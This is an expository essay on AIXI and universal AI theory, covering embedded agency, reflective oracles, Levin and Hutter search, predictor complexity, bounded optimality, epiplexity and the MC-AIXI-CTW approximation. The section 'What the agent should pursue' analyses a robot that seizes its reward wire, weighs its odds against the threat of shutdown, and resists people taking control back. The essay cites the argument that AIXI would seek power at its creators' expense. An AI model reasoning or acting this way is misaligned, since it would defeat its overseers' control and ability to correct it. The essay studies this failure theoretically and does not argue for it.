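In many tasks this does no harm. In chess, the board's next position depends on the move, not on how the player chose it, so an ordinary program can describe the board even if the player is incomputable. Problems arise when the environment's response depends on the agent's hardware or on another agent's prediction of what the first will do.

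### The anvil

Suppose a robot runs a very good approximation of AIXI on a computer in its chest, and can pull a lever that drops an anvil on that computer. Critics of AIXI have suggested that the robot might pull the lever to see what happens.

AIXI can represent one of the consequences, the end of its percepts, because some programs stop printing percepts as soon as the agent pulls the lever. AIXI normally treats this as the end of all reward. Whether it leaves the lever alone depends on how much weight those programs have, and its own survival gives it little evidence about what that weight should be. For example, AIXI might start with equal weights on two hypotheses: everyday life is safe, or each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of being the last. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the second weight by 0.9, so after 50 cycles the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of about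 0.5 per cent. This happens even if the hypothesis is true, because a dead agent makes no more updates. But if the agent has never pulled the lever, those 50 cycles are no evidence about the anvil. It has to rely on its prior and on indirect evidence, such as the sight of anvils crushing other machines.

AIXI cannot represent the fact that its choices come from its computer, because all of its hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

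Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 for a right action in a radioactive room, 0 for a wrong one there, and always 6 for working elsewhere. Radiation turns half of its right actions into wrong ones, so working in the room is worth 5 on average. In the robot's record, right actions brought 10 and wrong ones 0. AIXI values the room at 10 because its equation takes the maximum over its later actions. Failures never lower that value, because each one appears in the record as the agent's own bad choice.

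Wyeth and Hutter have a fix for this, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates the actions it would have chosen in the past and puts those in its record in place of the robot's actual actions. In this record, the right action brought 10 only half the time. AIXI can learn this as easily as it learns the odds of a slot machine, so it stays out of the room. It still does not represent itself as a computer, and treats the interference as one of the rules of its environment.

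The same repair might solve the anvil problem. Engineers could tamper with the computer in harmless ways and let the robot observe the results. Programs that predict the effects of tampering would gain weight, and the simpler ones would probably also predict that crushing the computer does permanent damage. This argument is plausible but is not a proof, and it depends on engineers who already know what the robot needs to learn. The engineers could instead give the robot low rewards when its body is damaged, which would work like pain. People who believed in an immaterial soul usually looked after their bodies, but they also felt pain, and people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly.

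*Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that can rewrite itself. Someone could connect AIXItl's output to its own source code, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, so Hutter's theorem about AIXItl would not apply to it.

### Predicting actions as well as percepts

An obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so that each program must predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Theorists generally assumed this would fail. Wyeth (2025) reports in a post having looked for, but not found, a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analysed the modified agent, which they call joint AIXI.

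Ordinary AIXI learns one of the simplest possible environments, in which each percept copies the action before it, whatever actions it takes. But for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's forecasts provably never settle on the copied percept. Joint AIXI weights programs by how well they predict actions as well as percepts, so a program that models the environment exactly can still lose weight relative to others if it predicts the actions poorly.

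The proof assumes that an adversary chooses an incomputable sequence of actions. Joint AIXI's own actions are also incomputable, so it is hard to rule out that the agent would produce such a sequence, but Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it ever would. They also prove that if the agent rescales its forecasts at every step so that they add up to one, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. Their theorems therefore show that learning could fail in the worst case, which is much weaker than the critics' claim that AIXI would destroy itself.

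### Agents that predict each other

Two AIXIs that interact have a similar problem. Each is incomputable, so neither has the other among its hypotheses, and the guarantee that each one's forecasts will converge no longer applies.

A Bayesian learner has a grain of truth if it gives some positive weight to the true hypothesis. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if players in a repeated game have a grain of truth about each other, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But this condition is difficult to meet. Suppose two players each have a list of possible opponents, and it includes only opponents who make the same move every time. Both players learn and adapt, so neither is on the other's list. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategies does not necessarily solve the problem, because the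 longer lists change what each player expects and therefore does, and the new strategies may be missing again. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large list that already contains the best strategies of the players who use it.

A halting oracle cannot supply this list because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not about agents that use the oracle. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A typical question is whether a given program will print 1 with probability above q.

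The oracle avoids the contradiction that rules out a solution to the halting problem because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold q in the query. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and a random answer is allowed.

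Reflective AIXI uses such an oracle and considers every environment that a program with the same oracle could produce. Its own policy is one of these programs, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. The random answers also remove the difficulty with exact ties between actions, since either choice is acceptable. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program given more and more time can therefore approach reflective AIXI's behaviour. Nobody has shown this for exact AIXI. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor study players who know only that their game belongs to some countable class.

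These results assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and theorists have no agreed reason to prefer one. An agent that predicts well can also still act badly, because a dogmatic prior can keep it from trying anything new.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes", which generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent that learns which universe it is in therefore also learns about itself, and its own choices become evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents.

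Suppose two copies of the same program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other copy does. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other copy's choice might assign probability p to the two choices matching. It then expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 5/7. For exact copies, p should be close to 1, so the agent would cooperate.

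The universal prior favours such links between agents. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs the agent's code only once. If that code takes 1,000 bits, the program is about 1,000 bits shorter than one for a universe with two unrelated agents of the same size, so its prior weight is about 2^1000 times as large. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior links the agent to its environment in this way on every reference machine.

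They also prove that if every agent has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives its true universe some prior probability, groups of such agents approach an equilibrium in which each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs. They meet this condition with either a reflective oracle or a new predictor that its own hypotheses can consult. The agents must also update exactly over every universe they consider possible, which no computer can do. An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can still stay wrong. Treating actions as evidence may make this worse, because an agent can take a departure from its usual policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

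It is also unclear how far ahead such an agent should plan. In their ideal version, the agent optimises all its later actions at once, which assumes it will control them. With that assumption, the cleaning robot would go back into the radioactive room. Wyeth's alternative, self-reflective AIXI, optimises only the next action and predicts the later ones from its record. It would predict that half its actions in the room will go wrong, so it would stay out.

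An agent that predicts its own behaviour may distrust itself for no good reason. Wyeth gives the example of an excellent swimmer that wants to reach another island but could choose to sink once in the water. Suppose staying put is worth 0.6, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it is less than 60 per cent likely to choose to swim once in the water, it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth published a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later added a note that the proof is broken and the theorem is probably false as stated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planning steps, there is an environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs.

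### Is there an unbounded solution for embedded agents?

AI theorists have accepted AIXI as a solution, given unlimited compute, for an agent separated from its environment by an impermeable barrier. But they have said that nobody has such a solution for an agent that its environment can alter or destroy. The newer results only partly solve this problem.

Variants of AIXI have made the most progress on the problem of other agents. With a reflective oracle, reflective AIXI fully specifies an agent that can learn about others as powerful as itself. Hardened AIXI and self-reflective AIXI each handle some cases of interference with the agent's actions, but neither comes with a general proof that it behaves well. Self-modification is still an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter write that it is not clear how even reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent builds better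 versions of itself.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent that consists only of bits on the environment's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter say this specification appears to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

The problem may not have a single answer. In a computable world, every agent has limited compute, so an embedded agent with unlimited compute can only be the limit of larger and larger agents. Wyeth points out that this limit might depend on how fast the agent grows compared with its environment.

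Unlimited compute also removes some questions that an embedded agent faces. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, imagined a box of ten prizes that an agent can open only by doing a very long calculation. The box destroys its contents if it detects too much heat from the agent's computer. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own calculations would learn from experience that they produce heat. That seems right, but it applies to approximations, since AIXI itself never has to ration its calculations.

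Genewein and colleagues call universal AI, the ideal that AIXI defines, "theoretically well understood". That description is fair for an agent that is separate from its environment, and work on reflective oracles has made it largely fair for groups of ideal agents. It is not yet fair for an agent that can damage or rebuild itself.

### What the agent should pursue

Even a complete theory of embedded agents would not specify what the agent should pursue. AIXI pursues the number in its reward channel, even if that number doesn't measure what it was meant to.

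Suppose a teacher rewards a robot for good work through a wire that can carry at most 1 per cycle, and the robot earns 0.6 on average. It could try to take over the wire and send itself 1 in every cycle. If 100 cycles remain and a failed attempt loses only that cycle's reward, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds about 1.5 per cent. If the teacher would respond to failure by switching the robot off for good, the chance has to exceed 60 per cent. The threat of being switched off deters a weak robot, but a more capable one would have a better chance of success. Once it controlled the wire, it would also have a reason to stop people from taking it back.

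Changing what the teacher rewards would not help much, because the robot would still get the same reward of 1 from the wire. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write that whatever form of reward its creators chose, AIXI would arguably seek power, even at their expense.

A robot that seizes its reward wire makes no mistake by AIXI's definition. The definition ranks policies by expected reward, so it gives no way to judge whether the reward was worth pursuing. Shannon's exhaustive search has the same limitation. If someone swapped the values of a win and a loss, the search would play perfectly to get checkmated, and more compute would not help it choose between the two goals.

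In Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI, the designer chooses a utility function that assigns a value to the whole history. This agent does not need a reward channel, and without one it has no reward signal to seize. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which values surprising observations, is one example.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and 0 if it never does. Like Hutter's agent that never takes a holiday, it can always do better by waiting one more cycle. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the total.

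The designer still has to find the right utility function, and Wyeth and Hutter's functions depend only on the agent's actions and percepts. A designer who wants a tidy room might assign high utility to histories in which the camera shows one. The agent could then get high utility by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens. To make utility depend on the room itself, the designer would need a function that can locate the room inside each program that might be the environment, and those programs may represent the room in completely different ways.

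## How much compute a piece of knowledge saves

If builders lack efficient methods, the compute a method saves is a measure of its value. In theory, each bit of knowledge exactly halves the compute needed for one kind of search. For other kinds, the saving per bit varies without limit, and no amount of compute can replace some knowledge.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a general way to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains the method by starting with two programs. If either might solve the problem and nobody knows which is faster, running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search runs every program at once in this way. Infinitely many programs can't all get equal shares of the time, so a program p of ℓ(p) bits gets a fraction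 2^(−ℓ(p)) of it. The search ends when some program prints an answer that passes the check.

For any program p that solves the problem, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound

search time ≤ 2^(ℓ(p)) × (running time of p + time to check its answer).

If a 40-bit program can find and check an answer in 1,000 steps, the search takes at most about 10^15 steps, or a thousandth of a second on a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second. If the program is 100 bits long and just as fast, the bound rises to about 40 million years. An ordinary computer can run the candidate programs in turn, with a time limit that doubles each round. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), this method doubles the bound.

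Levin also defined a complexity measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. One extra bit of length raises this measure by the same amount as doubling the running time.

### What a bit is worth

Someone who knows the first k bits of the program can skip every program that starts differently. That leaves ℓ(p) − k bits to find, so the bound falls by a factor of 2^k. Knowing ten bits lowers it by a factor of about a thousand, and knowing about 33 bits, or roughly four characters of text, lowers it by ten orders of magnitude.

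The knowledge need not consist of literal bits of the program. Solomonoff observed in the 1980s that experience with old problems lets a solver describe useful programs more briefly, for instance by reusing parts of earlier solutions. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, made this into a theorem for tasks with a reliable checker. The largest speed-up that a universal solver can get from training on a dataset D satisfies

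log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the algorithmic information that D shares with the solution h. Roughly, it is the number of bits by which D shortens the shortest description of h. Data that cut a description from 100 bits to 67 could make the search about ten billion times faster, while a terabyte of coin flips would be useless.

Achille and Soatto also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data and the tasks. A solver without any data could find that process by trying every description of that length. Data from a simple source can therefore save only a limited amount of search, and learning can save the most when the source is complex. The usual view that simplicity makes learning easier applies to a learner that needs accurate predictions from little data. Achille and Soatto's solver can always reach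 the right answer by brute force, so learning only makes it faster.

The equation gives an upper limit, and a real training run may fall far below it because algorithmic information doesn't account for the time needed to extract it. An RSA public key, for example, shares nearly all its information with its prime factors, but computing the factors from the key takes far too long.

### Searches that are not blind

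Each bit of knowledge halves the search when the searcher learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10^10 settings, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, 100 trials are enough. Knowing that the dials click doesn't reveal any of the digits, but it reduces the search by a factor of 10^8. For a lock with a hundred dials, the same fact takes no more bits to state, but it reduces the search from 10^100 settings to 1,000 trials, a factor of 10^97.

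This does not contradict Levin's bound. Levin search could itself find the program "turn each dial until it clicks", though the search would multiply the running time by 2 to the power of that program's length. So k bits of knowledge never save much more than a factor of 2^k over Levin search, though they can save any amount over trying the settings one by one.

*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) analyses a case in which some of the feedback is misleading. The solution is one of the 2^100 end points of a tree that branches in two at each of 100 levels. There are 1,000 recognisable clues halfway down, and the solution lies below one of them. A searcher can find all the clues in about 2^50 steps and then search below each in turn. This takes about 1001 × 2^51 steps in total, or 2 × 10^18, compared with 10^30 for a search that ignores the clues.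 The clues save as much computation as knowing the first 39 turns of the path would.

The algorithm by Orseau and colleagues starts a search from every point it visits and divides its effort according to how promising each starting point looks. In the best case, q well-placed starting points reduce a search of T steps to about q times the q-th root of T. For T = 2^100 and q = 10, that is around 10,000 steps. The algorithm still has to be given a way to rate how promising each starting point is, which they expect a system could learn from data.

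Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year, which at Levin's rate would equal 1.6 bits of knowledge. That figure doesn't measure what the field learns in a year, because AI researchers do not search blindly.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices, for which he knew no check faster than the best multiplication method. His own algorithm replaces the check with a proof. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and does three jobs side by side:

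1. With 10 per cent of its time, it goes through all possible proofs. Whenever one establishes that some program meets the specification within a certain running time, it adds that program and its time limit to a list.
2. With another 10 per cent, it works out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
3. With the remaining 80 per cent, it runs the program with the lowest known limit for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up, until one finishes.

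For every program p that has such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit of p, and d and c do not depend on x. If the limit is easy to compute, the first term dominates once the inputs are large enough. The schoolbook method multiplies matrices in about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one needs a multiple of n^2.81. Suppose that a method with n² log n steps exists, along with a proof, but nobody has discovered it. Hutter's algorithm would already be within a factor of five of it on very large matrices.

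Without the fast program and its proof, Hutter's algorithm has to search for them, which adds a constant number of steps, c. Hutter estimates c at about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is around 10^309 steps, far beyond Lloyd's estimate for the universe. Computer scientists usually leave out constants when they compare algorithms, which treats 10^42 the same as 1. Hutter offers his result as a warning against this habit. A mathematician who already has the fast program and its proof avoids c, and one who knows the first k bits of the proof can divide c by about 2^k.

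*The New AI* notes that a constant added to the running time is generally better than one that multiplies it, as in Levin search, but that either can make a method useless in practice. The added constant applies only once, because the list of proven programs remains valid for later inputs.

Hutter also shows that feeding his algorithm the shortest program that provably solves a problem produces a program that is nearly as short as possible and, on large inputs, has a running time within a factor of five of the fastest. Beyond that factor, a longer program can save only a fixed number of steps. But that number can be larger than the universe could perform, so the longer program may be the only one that finishes on any input people care about.

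The guarantee covers only programs with proofs. Without this restriction, there might be no fastest program to match, because some problems have an endless series of ever faster programs. Hutter says the theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms are short and make up for their lack of knowledge by running for a very long time. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short program could do the same for prediction. Legg allowed the program unlimited time and data but required it to be computable, which Solomonoff's predictor is not.

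In Legg's setting, a predictor reads the beginning of a sequence of bits and always finishes with a guess about the next bit. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes in predicting that sequence. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof uses the sequence from Putnam's argument, in which every bit is the opposite of what a given predictor p guesses. A program can print this sequence using p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, because p gets every bit of it wrong. So p's complexity must be at least n minus a small constant.

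Predictors close to this minimum exist. Legg describes one that stores a single number, h, the number of programs of at most n bits that never stop printing. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed far enough, then copies one that agrees with the data. Once the sequence is long enough, those h programs are exactly the ones that never stop printing. The predictor's length is nearly all h, and no program can calculate h for every n, so extra compute cannot replace this knowledge.

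Legg then showed that mathematics cannot identify the most powerful predictors. For any consistent system of axioms that can express such claims, there is a value of n above which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n. If it could, a short program could search the proofs for the first such result and print the predictor. The program would need only the axioms and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. But the predictor would have a complexity of at least about n, too high for a short program to print. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

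The theorem applies to predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including those that take extremely long to generate. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For instance, one that always guesses 0 eventually learns any sequence that ends in zeros, however complex its beginning. The theorem therefore does not show that AI must become more complicated as it improves.

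Legg shows that these slow sequences cause all the difficulty. One short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence, however complex, if some program prints its first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs each program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, finds the first one whose output matches the data, and predicts that program's next bit. The limit can be much higher than 2^n, such as 2^(2^n), as long as it is computable. With the 2^n limit, the predictor needs about 2^(2n+2) steps per guess, so it reaches Lloyd's estimate for the universe at the 200th bit.

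Any source that a physical computer could simulate satisfies a limit of this kind, so the theorem still allows short practical predictors, though they may be slow. Legg points out that the argument still works if complexity includes computing time, because printing the opposite of a guess takes hardly longer than making it. A predictor that must learn every sequence up to complexity n, and answer about as quickly as the sequences are generated, therefore has to be about n bits long, and a shorter one would need more time.

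Even this applies only to a predictor that has to learn everything. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) see no hope for an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data, but useful systems need to learn only the patterns that people care about. Legg also measures the predictor before it has seen any data. A short training program can fill billions of parameters from text, so the size of a trained model is not evidence for the theorem.

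### The best program for a given machine

A designer usually has a particular computer and wants the best program for it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make this the definition of an ideal agent. They criticise the older ideal of a program that eventually finds the right action. A chess program of that kind may take 10^50 times too long, and it goes on calculating after its clock has run out. Choosing the best calculation for each move does not solve the problem, since making that choice takes calculation too. They therefore apply the standard to whole programs:

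bounded-optimal program = arg max (over programs l that machine M can run) V(l, M, E).

V(l, M, E) is the expected value of what happens when M runs l in the environments E, including the effects of any delay.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that must sort each letter before the next arrives. It has three rules for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unsorted letter is worth nothing. The second column below adds to their example a machine that runs every rule twice as fast.

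| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in turn, using the best answer so far | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The 5-second rule is as good as any program in the table on the original machine, but the 7-second rule is best on the faster one. A designer who upgraded the hardware and kept the old program would get 0.375 instead of 0.455, so some of the benefit of extra compute depends on knowing how to use it.

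AIXI's equation has no term for the machine, and no machine can run it. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, always exists for a machine with finite memory, because at least one of the finitely many possible programs must score highest. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but they admit they can't yet identify it. They can prove that a program is optimal in simple cases like the mail sorter, where the designer already knows each rule's speed and quality. Their definition of bounded optimality gives a better target than AIXI's, but it doesn't include a method for finding the optimal program.

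### What an observer with limited compute can learn

Kolmogorov complexity does not capture much of the knowledge that saves compute. A chess endgame table lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left. It can be enormous, but a short program could generate it from the rules, so it contains almost no algorithmic information. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) calls such a table work-reducing information, which is stored information that lowers the minimum work needed for the same result. Sunehag applies the idea to OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. By Sunehag's standard, the proof improves mathematicians' understanding if it gives them ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems, however much effort it took to find. A paper posted the next day used the theorem to prove a further result.

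Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what an observer with limited compute can learn from data. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data with its help.

The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer can find in the time allowed. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

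The difference from older measures is clearest for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. To an observer with unlimited time, the string contains only the information in the seed and the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that to a fast observer nearly every bit is random, with almost no structure to learn. Computation can also create structure. The chess program AlphaZero started with the rules and a short learning algorithm, and ended with megabytes of useful parameters.

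Finzi and colleagues found that each bit of knowledge also halved the compute needed in an experiment with a trained neural network. They applied a simple rule four times to a row of 32 black or white cells, hid the first h cells of the starting row and trained a language model to predict the final row. The compute needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network had to try all 2^h possibilities. In another task, they hid part of a table of probabilities that had generated a sequence of symbols. The model learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence itself, a method that the program generating the data never used. As with the lock, the extra compute needed when information was missing depended on whether the data gave partial feedback.

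A third experiment compared two ways of predicting the distant future of a row of cells. One network predicted the final row directly, while the other worked out the rows in between. Below a certain amount of compute, the direct network did better, probably by learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Its epiplexity rose as it learned more of them. Above that threshold, the step-by-step network abruptly did better and epiplexity dropped, probably because there was now enough compute to apply the short rule row by row. Knowledge of the patterns was useful only to an observer without enough compute to simulate every step.

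For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how far and for how long a network's error falls during training. This simpler estimate is a rule of thumb, and it is often several times higher than their stricter one, which takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The two usually rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both take too much compute to train a network on directly. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images had the least. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images looked random. Text's high epiplexity may help explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks, but high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure in a dataset is useful for a particular task.

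Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity in natural data to keep rising with compute, except perhaps at extraordinarily large budgets. A much shorter program might account for the same data by simulating the basic laws of physics, but it would probably need more compute than any physical observer could have.

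## What it took to build working approximations

A program based on AIXI's equation can run only if it replaces both the sum over environment programs and the search through every possible future with methods that need less computation. Veness and colleagues did this in 2009 and tested the resulting agent on a set of small games. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, after the Monte Carlo tree search it uses to plan and the context-tree weighting it uses to learn.

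### Context trees instead of programs

The agent's hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which forecast the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree might use only the last bit if it is a 1, but the last two if it is a 0. Each end point counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. After a zeros and b ones, it forecasts a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). After three ones and no zeros, that probability is 0.875.

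The agent has no advance information about which recent bits matter, so it averages the forecasts of every tree up to a maximum depth. As in Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit needed to describe a tree's shape halves its weight, so simpler trees count more. The number of trees is a problem even at small depths, with 458,330 possible shapes at a maximum depth of five.

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens had published a way round this in 1995. Context-tree weighting keeps a single full tree and gives each node a probability

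P(node) = ½ × C(node) + ½ × P(0-branch) × P(1-branch),

where C(node) is the probability that the counting rule assigns to all the bits seen in that node's context. The first half covers the possibility that earlier bits don't matter, and the second half covers the possibility that the tree should split on one more bit. Nodes at the maximum depth use C alone. The value at the top of the tree is exactly the weighted sum over all the shapes. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so a five-level tree needs six updates instead of 458,330.

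Veness and colleagues adapted the method to an agent. The agent's actions become part of the context, but the method does not predict them, and each bit of the percept has its own tree. If the next percept depends, with fixed probabilities, on a limited number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But many regularities do not have this form. For example, AIXI would learn to predict the digits of π, whereas a suffix tree would keep treating them as random.

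### Sampled futures instead of all of them

A full search was impractical even for the small games. In the largest, a simplified Pac-Man, the agent's encoding uses 26 bits per cycle. Looking four cycles ahead could therefore mean comparing 2^104 futures, or about 2 × 10^31, so the agent usually sampled 500 instead.

It builds a tree of possible futures in memory, one simulated future at a time. Wherever the simulation reaches a choice of action that it has met before, it picks the action with the highest value of

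average reward so far + C × √(log T / Tₐ),

where the average is on a scale from 0 to 1, T is the number of visits to this point, Tₐ is the number of times the simulation has tried the action there, and C is a constant. The second term is large for neglected actions, so the search keeps returning to them, though it spends most of its time on promising ones. The context trees supply the percepts at random, according to their forecasts. On reaching a new point, the simulation adds it to the tree, finishes with random actions and uses the total reward to update the averages along its path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. With enough simulations, these averages converge to the values that a full search would give.

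Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári had introduced the underlying algorithm in 2006, and programs for the board game Go were already using it. Veness and colleagues extended it to plan with a learned model that keeps updating on the imagined percepts.

### The games and the scores

The agent started each game without the rules. It first learned while taking many random actions, then played 5,000 cycles with no random actions. The next table gives the experience and search time it needed for near-optimal play on a workstation with eight processor cores. The last column shows the result of replacing the tree search with a simpler planner, which only averages random futures after each possible first action.

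| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
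| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, the agent can expect a reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 from opening the door it thinks is safe. If it listens again and gets the same answer, it can be 97 per cent sure, and the expected reward from opening that door rises to about 6.7. The agent had to learn all of this from its percepts.

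The extended version raises the gold to 30, but the agent starts in a chair. Listening works only while it is sitting, and it must stand up to open a door. The simpler planner assumes that its later actions will be random, so it rates standing up as very bad, because opening a door at random often releases the tiger. It scored −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever. In the other seven games the two planners scored almost the same, and Veness and colleagues conclude that those games depend more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

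Pac-Man was the hardest test, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent moves through a maze of 17 × 17 cells with four ghosts, but sees only the walls next to it, whether a ghost or food is in a direct line of sight, whether there is food nearby, and whether a power pill is in effect. It gains 10 points for eating food and 100 for clearing the maze, and loses 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its short memory may have contributed to these problems, since its trees used only the last 96 bits, or just under four cycles. More experience and more search both improved its score.

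### Why it did not scale

One of the two main limitations Veness and colleagues name is the choice of hypotheses, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. A suffix tree reads backwards from the latest bit and can't skip any. If only the tenth bit back is useful and the nine more recent bits are random, the tree still has to split on all nine, so it learns the same thing separately in 512 branches. One camera image contains millions of bits. Kuhn poker has a deck of only three cards, yet the agent needed five million cycles to play it well.

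The second limitation is exploration. The agent looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so it ignored the value of information that would become useful only after that. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take some actions at random. In Pac-Man, almost every action was random at first, and more than a third still were after 100,000 cycles.

AIXI supplied the overall design, which is to weight hypotheses by simplicity, average their forecasts and choose the action with the highest expected reward. To run, the agent also needed a compression algorithm, a search method from computer Go, and settings that people chose for each game, including the agent's memory, horizon and exploration rate. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that can guide the design of algorithms, and it was useful to them in that way. But it gave them no way to choose a class of hypotheses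 that was broad enough to describe the real world and could be searched with a practical amount of computation.

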